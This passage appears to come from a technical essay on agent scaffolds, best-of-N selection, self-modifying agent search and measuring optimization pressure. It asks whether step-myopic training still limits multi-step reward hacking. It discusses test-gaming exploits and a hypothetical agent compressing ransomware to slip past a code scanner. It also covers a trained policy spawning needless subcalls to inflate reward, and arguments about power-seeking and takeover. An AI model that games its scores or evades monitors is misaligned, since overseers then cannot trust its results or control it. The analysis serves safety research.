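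Because the calls are part of the code, one short loop can start thousands of them. Comparing every pair among 1,000 entries takes about 500,000 comparisons, which no model could write out as individual requests. One benchmark in the table requires this kind of pairwise work, and the other consists of questions about large code repositories. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call a model, at depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the called models can make calls of their own.

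| Setting | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20.0 |
| Depth 0 | 43.9 | 17.3 | 66.0 |
| Depth 1 | 58.0 | 23.1 | 56.0 |
| Depth 2 | 65.5 | 19.0 | 54.0 |
| Depth 3 | 76.0 | 21.1 | 44.0 |

Deeper recursion improved GPT-5's results on the pairs benchmark but steadily worsened Qwen3-Coder's on the code questions. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute this to programming errors, which Qwen3-Coder made more of and which the called models also made at greater depth. The exact figures are uncertain because the GPT-5 system used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls and the pairs benchmark has only 20 questions.

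On a test of problems with many interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% in the recursive scaffold, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. These results indicate that the scaffold let the model carry out a plan for dividing the work, but that people had to supply part of the plan.

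Recursion can also hide the purpose of a step. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a follow-up to Yang and colleagues' work, keeps the rule that a child call reads only its own text and returns only its answer. An overseer who saw only a request to write a function that emails every address in a list couldn't tell whether it was for a newsletter or a fraud. In the logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues attached the original problem to every call, which would make the purpose easier to see but lengthens the prompt.

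### How much structure helps

A scaffold's designer can divide a task into subtasks in advance, but a more detailed division isn't always better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, tested this on 32 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. One model wrote a plan with between one and ten steps, and a second model, GLM-5, carried it out. The pass rate rose up to six steps and then declined, because the steps in shorter plans were too large to complete reliably and longer plans set milestones that weren't natural stopping points for the model. GLM-5 attempted each task only once at each plan length, so the peak at six is a rough estimate.

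Instructions had a similar effect in a second experiment, where a model described charts from incomplete data. When the researchers gave it rules to respect the limits of the data, the rate of unsupported claims stayed at about 35%, however many rules there were. As they added general rules to give a fuller analysis, the rate rose from 20% to nearly 90%.

Wang and colleagues then ask how much of a task the scaffold should specify before leaving the rest to the policy. If each of *m* specified steps succeeds with probability *q*, and the policy completes the remainder alone with probability $t_m$, the chance of success is $q^m t_m$. Specifying another step helps only if it raises the policy's chance of completing the remainder enough to offset the risk that the step fails. The figures below are invented, with q = 0.92 and ten steps in all.

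| Steps specified | They all succeed | Policy completes the rest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 55% |
| 6 | 61% | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 43% | nothing left | 43% |

In this example, a partial plan of three steps is best. Wang and colleagues also found that partial plans worked best in a simulation where agents had to add numbers up to a target, and the best plan was shorter for stronger agents. They report only one case on a real task, in which a model solved a scheduling problem when given just the first three steps of a plan, but kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished when given the full plan. In the simulation, more retries helped only up to a point, because they can't fix a step the agent has no way to complete.

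There is little evidence for partial plans on real tasks. If the pattern holds, designers will specify less of each task as models improve, and more of the planning will move from readable scaffold code into the policy's outputs.

### Searching for a better scaffold

Developers can also have a program search for a scaffold. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) has a model write new agents as code. The model reads an archive of earlier designs, describes an idea for another, checks twice that it is new, and writes a function that calls language models to solve a task. The program tests the function on example questions, lets the model try up to five times to fix errors, and adds the result to the archive.

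*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested whether the archive was useful by running three versions of the method on four sets of questions. Hand-written agents averaged 49.0 on the new questions across the four sets.

| Earlier generated designs the model could read | Best design during the search | Same design on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.0 | 52.2 |
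| None | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| Only the best | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The version that read all the earlier designs did worse than the version that read none. With only three runs of each version, the difference between the version that read none and the third version isn't meaningful. The version that read none generated its agents separately and kept the one with the highest score, which is best-of-N sampling applied to scaffolds. That agent scored about four points lower on new questions, as one would expect after selecting on noisy scores. El and colleagues also calculated that the designs repaid the cost of the search on only two of the four sets, and only after more than 15,000 questions.

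*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system, in which the agent rewrites its own scaffold. The name comes from a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. This system uses a benchmark score instead of a proof. It started with one coding agent that had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a feature and added it to its own code. The new version joined the archive if it still worked and could still edit code.

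The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models stayed frozen, and the gains came from additions such as better editing tools, ways of handling long contexts, and a step where the system reviewed its own work. Chance can't explain the rise. If 80 scaffolds each solved 20% of problems on average and took a hypothetical 200-problem test, the luckiest would score about 27%. The new features also helped with other models and other tasks.

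The archive lets the search benefit from changes that help only much later. A new tool may not raise the current score but may make a later feature possible, and the search can still build on it because every agent in the archive keeps some chance of producing descendants. Versions of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search by the productivity of all an agent's descendants. This measure resembles a long-horizon return, but it applies to scaffolds and doesn't change the policy's training. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this work.

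Zhang, Hu and colleagues say their work relies on the assumption that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding ability. This is open to doubt, since Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked training data. A search over scaffolds rewards any instruction or tool that raises the pass rate, including one that makes such false successes more common. The search can then store that change as ordinary code, where it affects every later task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their experiments in isolated environments with human oversight, and the agents could not modify the program that chose among them.

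### A script for paperclips

Before most of these systems existed, a forum writer called Veedrac described how such a loop might arise by accident. The 2022 story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* features a very capable text predictor with no goals, no memory between calls, and no ability to plan for more than about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model outputs a short shell script that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code that implements each idea, and runs the code.

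The owner decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the owner had. The script might have crashed, or ordered a lot of paperclips. Or one call might have noticed that the programs were poorly coordinated and written a new script to fix this, which led to further scripts. Eventually, one branch might have started recording results in a database and shut down the others. In Veedrac's words, the system "is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". The model would have produced this outcome without aiming for it, because a program that pursues the goal happened to be a good answer to the question it was given.

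The argument requires a model that can suggest such a program and get it working. Work on recursive language models shows that current models can write programs that call models, but usually only after the scaffold has told them how. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), for example, the prompt lists the functions that start new calls. By contrast, the model in the story had to invent the name of the command that calls it. Its script also misspells a variable, so as printed, every request for code would contain an empty suggestion. Current agents can often fix such mistakes because they see the error message, but the results for Qwen3-Coder show that mistakes can also spread through nested calls.

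Someone must also run the code, and in 2022 it looked as though a careful person could refuse. Agent scaffolds are now built to execute the model's code, so anyone who deploys one has made that choice in advance. Isolated environments and limited permissions can restrict what the code reaches, but a loop that runs unattended lacks the story's safeguard of a person who reads each script first.

Finally, the loop has to keep what works. The script in the story runs each idea once and compares nothing, so selection begins only when a later program starts to record results. Veedrac offers no evidence that a model would add this recording step unprompted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the archive and the selection rule. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey on self-improvement, comes somewhat closer because it changes its own tools while it works on a task, but it is still far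 from building its own selection process and letting that replace the original program. The story is therefore more convincing as an account of what a deliberately built loop can do with a model that has no goals than as a prediction that such a loop will appear by itself.

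## Where the optimization pressure sits

In the trivial-tests example, a selection program with no information about software raised an exploit's frequency from 1% to 63%. The policy that wrote the exploit had never received credit for it. Determining which part of the system was responsible requires a measure of how much each part changes the outcome. According to the wiki page *Defining optimization*, researchers in agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimizing system. The most useful starting points are two informal essays.

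### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of possible outcomes and a baseline that describes what would happen without any optimization. The optimization power behind an outcome *x* depends on how rarely the baseline produces something at least as good:

$$\text{power}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P_0(\text{outcome ranked at least as high as } x)}$$

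If a puzzle has eight equally likely states and only one is solved, solving it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each extra bit means the target is half as likely under the baseline.

The same idea works for one component of a system. Let E be the set of outcomes that some objective ranks above a chosen level. The component's optimization pressure toward E is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(E \text{ with the component})}{P(E \text{ with a neutral substitute})}$$

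In the trivial-tests example, E is the exploit, and a neutral substitute for outcome selection is to return a random attempt. Selecting among 100 attempts multiplies the exploit's probability by about 63, or 6.0 bits. The maximum is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, because choosing among N attempts can multiply a probability by at most N. With 300 attempts, the maximum is 8.2 bits, but selection contributes only 6.6 because the exploit's probability can't exceed 100%.

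These figures describe pressure toward a single event. The KL divergence of best-of-100, by contrast, is an average over everything the program returns, and is at most 3.62 nats (5.2 bits).

### Pressure without capability or goals

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates the difference with a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, but he is no more intelligent. Similarly, a coding policy with permission to release software can affect more than the same policy without it.

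A system with a low bit count can still be harmful. Another commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin and builds a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. By Yudkowsky's measure, it has contributed about one bit, because the coin had a 50% chance of landing tails anyway.

The count of bits also doesn't measure search effort. The ten-step plan discussed earlier has a probability of 0.2^10, so reaching it reliably takes 23 bits, whether a program samples millions of complete attempts or uses a perfect step scorer to find the plan in 50 draws. Here "optimization pressure" means only the change in probabilities, though some writers use the term for search effort.

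A system can also optimize without having a goal. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley fits this definition weakly, and a team building a house fits it more strongly, because the team will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. The bug-fixing script fits it to some extent, since its loop can redo an edit that someone deletes halfway through. Conversely, an AI with ambitious goals exerts no optimization pressure on anything outside itself if its only connection to the world is its sensors.

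### Three tests

The replacement test swaps one component for a neutral substitute, runs the whole system again and compares the results. The substitute should do the component's routine work without any information about the objective. Removing the component without replacing it overstates the contribution of anything the system needs to run. Flint discusses an example from Daniel Filan, who asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Swapping in another healthy liver wouldn't change the person's income, so the liver's contribution under the replacement test is zero.

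In the bit count, stages are taken in order, and each stage's contribution is the increase in probability between its input and its output. The objective test requires no experiment, only a check of whether the distant outcome is part of what each component's training or code scores.

The table shows the results of the tests for best-of-100 selection, where the system returns the exploit 63% of the time. The substitute policy writes trivial tests a tenth as often as the original.

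| Component | Exploit rate with the substitute | Bits | Objective covers the finished attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 9.5% | 3.3 above the substitute | No |
| Scorer, replaced by random scores | 1% | 6.0, shared with the selection program | Yes |
| Selection program, replaced by taking the first attempt | 1% | 6.0, shared with the scorer | Only through the scorer |

Outcome selection plays the larger role by all three tests. We can also divide the 6.0 bits between the two steps. The share of returned attempts with trivial tests rises from 5% to about 65%, which is 3.7 bits. Among these attempts, the share that exploits the trivial tests rises from 20% to about 98%, which is 2.3 bits. More than half of the pressure therefore falls on the first step, although nothing scores that step by itself.

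### Cases that divide the tests

Suppose a generator picks each step of the ten-step plan at random from five options, and a perfect scorer checks finished plans until one works. Selection contributes all 23 bits, because the generator does no better than chance. The pressure comes from selection under each of the tests, but selection could not find the plan if the generator never proposed one of the plan's steps.

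Random generation is impractical for ordinary text. With 64 symbols, there are 2^600 possible texts of 100 characters. If about a billion (2^30) of them contain the trivial tests and the exploit, producing one takes 570 bits of optimization. Choosing among 100 random texts supplies at most 6.6 bits. A policy that writes a text with the tests and the exploit 1% of the time has already supplied about 563 bits, so whether the policy or selection contributed more bits depends on the baseline. The policy's own output is the natural baseline for measuring what deployment added, while measuring the effect of step-myopic training requires a comparison with the model before that training.

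Similarly, Yudkowsky points out that the chess computer Deep Blue was a single achievement to its programmers, but it had to run a new search for each game. People also tend to give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, because they take human ability as the baseline.

Now suppose a strong policy, which writes correct programs 90% of the time, is paired with a weak scorer. The scorer's ratings are unrelated to correctness, except that it rates highest an incorrect exploit that appears in 0.1% of attempts. Best-of-100 returns the exploit 9.5% of the time, and correctness falls to about 82%. Selection contributes 6.6 bits toward the exploit and −0.1 bits toward correct software. The replacement test and the bit count identify the policy as the source of correct programs, but the objective test points to the scorer, because only the scorer evaluates finished programs. A claim about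 where optimization pressure sits therefore has to specify the outcome that the pressure favors.

A person can also supply the selection. Suppose a user wants a business plan that will be profitable in five years and keeps asking a chatbot for new versions until she likes one. If she likes one in twenty, she contributes 4.3 bits of selection, but someone inspecting the developer's code would find no selection program. The objective test identifies the user, since she cares about profit in five years. However, she can only judge how the plan reads today, so her selection favors plans that convince her and perhaps hardly favors plans that make money.

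If she also explains each rejection, the policy can use her comments in the next version, so the improvement depends on both the comments and the policy's ability to apply them. Rerunning the conversation with "try again" in place of her comments would measure their effect on this policy, but a weaker policy might have gained nothing from them.

### Components that multiply each other's effect

Suppose a weaker policy produces the exploit in 0.01% of attempts and a stronger one in 1%. The table shows how often the system returns the exploit.

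| | One attempt | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| Stronger policy | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |

Starting from the weaker policy with one attempt, either switching to the stronger policy or using best-of-100 selection adds about one percentage point. Doing both adds 63, so most of the increase can't be attributed to either change alone. Bits are a better measure here because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The stronger policy contributes 6.6 bits and selection another 6.0, and counting selection first changes each figure by less than one bit.

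At 10,000 attempts, the division depends on whether the policy's improvement or selection is counted first. If the policy comes first, each gets 6.6 bits. If selection comes first, it gets 12.6 bits and leaves only 0.7 for the policy, because the exploit is already likely. The two tests disagree because the bit count puts the policy first and assigns it 6.6 bits, while the replacement test puts it last and assigns it 0.7. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders and assigns 3.7 bits to the policy and 9.6 to selection. This gives a unique answer, but averaging is a convention.

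A scorer and a selection program depend on each other even more. Ratings have no effect if nothing uses them, and picking at random from 100 attempts is no better on average than making one attempt.

Flint argues that the question of which part of a system does the optimizing often has no answer. A tree grows toward its full size and recovers from losing branches, but it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. He compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Even in a robot, he would not call the memory that stores its goal the "true" engine, because that memory does nothing without the rest of the machine.

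He does offer a narrower question that can often be answered for a composed system: which small change would redirect it toward a different target? In the bug-fixing script, editing one line of the test suite or the goal text could do this, whereas changing the policy's target would usually require more training. The tests and the goal text are therefore the easiest places to control the script's direction, even though the policy supplies most of the skill.

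### The same weights in different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The scores below are for an unpublished set of games.

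| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's summary gives the best result in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000.

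OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again on every turn.

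Neither change adds a scorer or a comparison of possible futures. The harness selects nothing, but it matters a great deal under the replacement test. It carries a plan from one turn to the next, much as the notes file does in the bug-fixing script. The scores can't be converted into bits, because they measure how efficiently the model acts compared with people, not how often it succeeds.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The headline overstates the harness's role, because replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra in the Standard harness also raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available, which probably makes them depend on it. The results therefore show how well a model and a harness fit together,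 and a model trained differently might gain less from the same adapter.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote route-finding, combat and patrol programs, along with a tool that checked their predictions against the game. The policy therefore built the search procedure during the run. Deleting one of these programs would hurt performance, but the policy might write another.

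Training also affects how much a model gains from search. *The Geometric Reasoner* (Zhuang, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests a search that leaves the model's weights unchanged. After each chunk of up to 512 tokens, the search tries eight small changes to the model's internal state, generates a short continuation from each, and proceeds from the one that scores best. The score combines the model's confidence in the continuation with measures of smoothness and variety. The search helped Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained on example solutions, much more than Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only two models, but it fits the explanation that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on fewer solutions and so leaves a search fewer to choose from.

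Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition illustrate the trade-off. The table compares the original model with versions trained using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and SimKO, a reinforcement learning method designed to preserve variety.

| Model | One sample correct | At least one of 128 correct | Gain from 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
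| Original | 18.7% | 28.4% | 0.60 bits |
| GRPO | 26.5% | 28.5% | 0.10 bits |
| SimKO | 27.5% | 33.0% | 0.26 bits |

The gain assumes a scorer that always recognizes a correct answer. GRPO added 0.50 bits to a single sample, but the total after 128 samples hardly changed. In effect, training built into the weights most of the improvement that selection could have supplied. This does not always happen, as the SimKO result suggests. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, GRPO also raised success with 128 samples from 71.2% to 79.5%, so it added solutions there that the original model rarely found.

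### How search results enter the weights

Developers can also move optimization pressure into the weights on purpose by training the policy on what a search has selected. In best-of-N distillation, the policy learns to produce in one attempt what it previously produced only as the best of N attempts. Expert iteration repeats the search and training, using the improved policy to generate each new round of candidates. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was trained this way. Its network learned to predict the moves its own tree search had chosen.

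Repetition compounds the effect. If a single draw scores no higher than *y* with probability F(y), the best of N does so with probability F(y)^N. A policy that learned to imitate the selected outputs perfectly would start the next round from that distribution. After *k* rounds, the probability is

$$F(y)^{N^k}$$

which is the same as selecting once from N^k samples of the original policy. With only four samples per round, the exploit's frequency in a single attempt rises as follows.

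| Rounds of training | Exploit in one attempt | Equivalent selection from the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 sample |
| 1 | 3.9% | Best of 4 |
| 2 | 15% | Best of 16 |
| 3 | 47% | Best of 64 |
| 4 | 92% | Best of 256 |

Real training imitates imperfectly, so the increase would differ. But after the fourth round, the exploit would still appear in most attempts even if someone deleted the selection program. A replacement test on the deployed system would now show that the optimization pressure is in the policy.

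As noted earlier, a policy trained on attempts that passed the tests is no longer step-myopic, even if the training code gives no reward for later steps. A comparison with outcome training explains why. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single final reward R(τ) and γ = 1 follows the gradient

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

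If R is 1 for attempts that pass and 0 for the rest, only passing attempts contribute to the update, and training makes every step in them more probable. Imitating the passing attempts among fresh samples pushes the weights in the same direction.

If the search instead chooses each step by approval, without using later results, the policy can learn from those choices and remain step-myopic, because no information about those results enters the data.

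### Training a policy for its scaffold

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train a policy inside the scaffold it will use. The policy can launch copies of itself on subtasks, and those copies can launch more, which produces a tree of calls. Every call in the tree earns a reward for its own task X plus an optional bonus for the success of its immediate children:

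$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

Here s is a success score between 0 and 1, and C(X) is the set of child calls. With λ = 0.4, a successful call with two successful children out of three earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.27.

A parent's decision to delegate earns credit when the child's answer later helps the parent succeed. The policy is therefore not step-myopic if a step is a single message or tool call, even with λ set to zero. A child, however, gets no reward for what its parent does with the answer. In a crafting game, the full method, which uses this local scoring, solved 89% of the evaluation tasks, compared with 79% for a version that gave every call the reward of the original task.

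When Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of successful children instead of the success rate, the policy learned to exploit the scaffold for reward by launching many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Overall success collapsed after about 40 training steps.

The main experiments on the crafting game used no bonus. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to work recursively, on only medium-difficulty tasks, solved 88% of the hard ones. The same model trained to work alone solved 20%. On a test of only 50 questions that required several web searches, the recursive model scored 40% and the other 24%. Each model was tested in the scaffold it had trained for, so the comparison measures the combined effect of training and recursion. Separating the two effects would also require testing the recursively trained model alone and the untrained model in the recursive scaffold.

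Gandhi and colleagues conclude that scaffolds should be designed around models, but also that "models should be trained to use them". They report that the developers of Kimi K2.5 have already partly done this by training the model that assigns work but leaving its helper models unchanged.

Training can also put search into a model's weights without any search program to copy. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) studies a small transformer that explores a hidden tree and earns a reward only when it finds the goal. The paper proves that training on trees one level deep, and then on trees two levels deep, teaches the transformer depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and backs up when it fails. One part of the network tracks which branches it has tried, and another detects failure and triggers the return. The same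 policy then succeeds on deeper trees. The proof covers a simplified network and task, but it shows that a policy run in a plain loop can carry out a full search procedure even when the scaffold's code has none.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) combines the policy and the scorer in one set of weights, which divides a task into subtasks, solves them and writes the rubrics for judging the results. An outside judge helps train only the rubric writing, while the policy learns to solve subtasks from its own rubric scores. At inference, a tree search uses the same rubrics to choose among branches, which added 2.43 points on a text-game benchmark. To replace the policy while keeping the scorer fixed, a tester must first save a separate copy of the weights to do the scoring.

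## Whether the policy's myopia still matters

If a selection program can supply most of the pressure toward an exploit, it may make little difference how developers trained the policy. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Step-myopic training exists to prevent multi-step plans that earn a high score but that no overseer would approve of if they understood them.
2. A program that selects finished attempts by their outcome picks such plans whenever the policy can produce them.
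3. Safety depends on what the deployed system does, not on what the policy would do alone.
4. Therefore, in a system with outcome-scored selection, the policy's myopia protects no one.

The premises are all nearly true, but they support only a weaker conclusion. A program can select only from the attempts it gets, and training affects how many of those attempts contain an exploit.

### How common the exploit is

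Step-myopic policies can produce these plans. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA-trained models tried multi-step hacks during training, so a program that compared enough of their finished attempts and picked the one with the highest measured reward would probably have picked a hack.

The number of attempts needed to produce an exploit depends on the training. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that outcome training raises the trivial-tests exploit to 90% of attempts, while step-myopic training leaves it at 1%. A user who runs a single attempt is 90 times less likely to get the exploit from the step-myopic policy. With ten attempts, the chance of getting it at least once is almost 100% for the outcome-trained policy and 9.6% for the step-myopic one. With 300 attempts, the step-myopic policy's chance rises to 95%, so most of the protection is gone.

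In this example, the only benefit of step-myopic training is that it doesn't make the exploit more common. It makes an exploit rarer only if the overseer disapproves of at least one of the steps, which may not happen. By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a multi-step hack contains at least two steps that are all needed for the high return, but none of them is enough alone. Each step can look harmless by itself. For example, an overseer who ignores test coverage gives the policy no reason to write fewer trivial tests.

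When the overseer does dislike the steps, even slightly, training makes each one rarer, and the effect grows with the length of the plan. The earlier ten-step plan takes about 9.8 million complete attempts to find if each step has a probability of 0.2. If training halves each of those probabilities, it takes 10 billion. But for a tree search with a perfect step scorer, the number of draws would rise only from 50 to 100. Making each step rarer therefore protects strongly against selection among whole attempts but only weakly against a search that can recognize promising steps.

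The sceptic's argument also doesn't apply to a program that selects steps only by an overseer's approval. If the overseer judges each candidate step without seeing or simulating what follows, selection adds no pressure toward a good final score. It can still favor an exploit's first step by accident, for example because simple tests are easier to get right.

Safety depends on the deployed system, but one policy can be part of many systems. A developer who sells access to a model usually doesn't control how many attempts each customer compares. Customers who run one attempt get the policy's own exploit rate, so for them the difference between a 1% rate and a 90% rate matters a great deal.

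### What selection doesn't teach the policy

Step-myopic training also removes the reward for using one call to set up a later one. Outcome selection doesn't restore this reward, because it doesn't change the policy's weights. If the program keeps an attempt in which the third call happened to help the twentieth, the third call is no more likely to help the twentieth in the next attempt.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the policy's myopia matters. An agent trained to make money using a computer discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware, but a scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. If developers continue ordinary training with the scanner's verdict as part of the reward, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA-trained agent wouldn't learn this, because compressed code looks no better to the overseer.

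Now suppose developers stop training and use the scanner only to select among attempts. If the agent sends ransomware in one attempt out of 1,000, and happens to compress it in 1% of those cases, undetected ransomware appears in one attempt out of 100,000. If developers select the best of 300 attempts, that attempt contains undetected ransomware at most 0.3% of the time. Continued outcome training, by contrast, could make sending compressed ransomware the agent's normal behavior.

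They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which breeds resistant bacteria. Selection at inference can pick an attempt that gets past the monitor, but it doesn't make the policy more likely to produce others like it. That protection ends if the company trains on the selected attempts, or if the scaffold saves the successful code and reuses it. Later attempts could then use a trick from the saved code that the weights never learned.

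The policy may still plan across calls, because it has learned from human text how people pursue goals and the scaffold supplies the goal. Step-myopic training removes one source of such planning, but the remaining sources existed before that training began.

### Samples that mislead the scorer by chance

Selection can return deceptive work even when the policy doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose a coding policy explains each edit to a reviewer, and one explanation in 200 mistakenly claims that the edit has passed a test. If the reviewer believes the claim and ranks that edit highest, a program that selects the top-ranked of 100 candidates will return one with the false claim 39% of the time, compared with 0.5% without selection.

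Khalaf and colleagues start from a fixed policy, typically one that developers have fine-tuned on examples, and derive conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect score in best-of-N sampling inevitably lowers true quality. Their proofs consider only how a program uses the policy's outputs and don't refer to intent.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a paper on a privacy-preserving version of best-of-N, explains why the scores themselves may not reveal the problem. One measure of success is the win rate, the probability that the selected response scores at least as high as a fresh draw from the policy. For best-of-N, this is

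$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

because the fresh draw has only one chance in N + 1 of being the highest of all N + 1 draws. At N = 300, the selected response wins 99.7% of the time by the scorer's own judgment. The average scoring error of the selected response, which the paper calls the hacking gap, can grow at the same time. If errors follow a bell curve, the gap grows without limit under ordinary best-of-N. The private version keeps it finite but accepts a win rate that stays below 100%.

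A growing gap doesn't always mean worse results, since true quality can rise while the score rises faster. But someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether true quality is rising or falling.

Approval-based selection has this problem too. It avoids pressure toward outcomes but adds pressure toward whatever impresses the overseer. In the online discussion of Ngo's criticism of myopic training, one commenter imagined a program that examines every possible action and chooses the one with the highest approval. If approval had no upper limit, or if the highest approval took a lot of work to get, the program could choose something that looked like taking over the world. The commenter expected more realistic searches to find only ways of manipulating the overseer and their immediate surroundings. Keeping N small limits this risk, and so does starting from a policy that was never rewarded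 in training for misleading anyone across several steps.

### Can separate approvals add up to a dangerous plan?

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner compared two ways of getting an AI to give him a fun day. One is to reward it according to an imperfect measure of how much fun he has. He expected an AI that maximized this reward to take over the world. The other is to train the AI on his approval of each action, based on whether he thinks it will lead to a fun adventure. He accepted that this AI would pursue some intermediate goals, because he wouldn't approve of actions that broke it. But for it to become dangerous, he wrote, "Many quasi-independently predicted approval judgments must cohere into a dangerous policy." He considered this possible but wasn't convinced it would happen.

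Ngo replied that the judgments aren't independent, because the supervisor evaluates every action by whether it will lead to a fun adventure. If gaining power would help, the supervisor will predict this each time and reward each step toward it. When Turner asked why this would lead the AI to seek power in particular, Ngo argued that a competitive AI needs a supervisor who values actions for the states they lead to, and that power helps the AI reach many valuable states.

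The probability that a supervisor approves every step of a dangerous plan depends heavily on whether its errors are independent. Suppose the plan has twenty steps and the supervisor wrongly approves each one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that it approves all twenty is 10^−20. If they all come from one misunderstanding of the plan, which the supervisor has 10% of the time, that probability is 10%.

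Real errors probably lie in between. A supervisor who misunderstands the purpose of a project will misjudge many of its steps in the same way, but may still notice when one step involves copying passwords. Turner's argument is strongest when dangerous plans contain steps that look bad for different reasons, and Ngo's when the steps are ordinary and only their combined purpose is harmful. MONA's protection also matters most in the latter case.

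A related comment responds to Ngo's point that every approval function has an equivalent reward function. Suppose someone assigns each action a fixed, random approval value. Some reward function makes the resulting behavior optimal, but nobody would expect random behavior to seek power. The equivalence therefore can't show that approval is as dangerous as reward. Whether it is depends on how the overseer decides what to approve.

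Turner later said he had been thinking about myopic reasoning, whereas Ngo was writing about myopic training. He thought they probably disagreed mainly over Ngo's claim that a reward function could penalize unauthorized power as effectively as approval could, if supervisors were equally able to notice it.

Selection at inference, which neither of them was discussing, weakens Turner's protection even if the errors are independent. If the policy produces each of the twenty dangerous steps 10% of the time, finding the whole plan takes 10^20 complete attempts on average. A tree search whose scorer recognizes each useful step needs only 200 draws on average. The scorer selects steps that fit together, so the plan no longer depends on the approvals to coordinate them.

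### Imitating a far-sighted process

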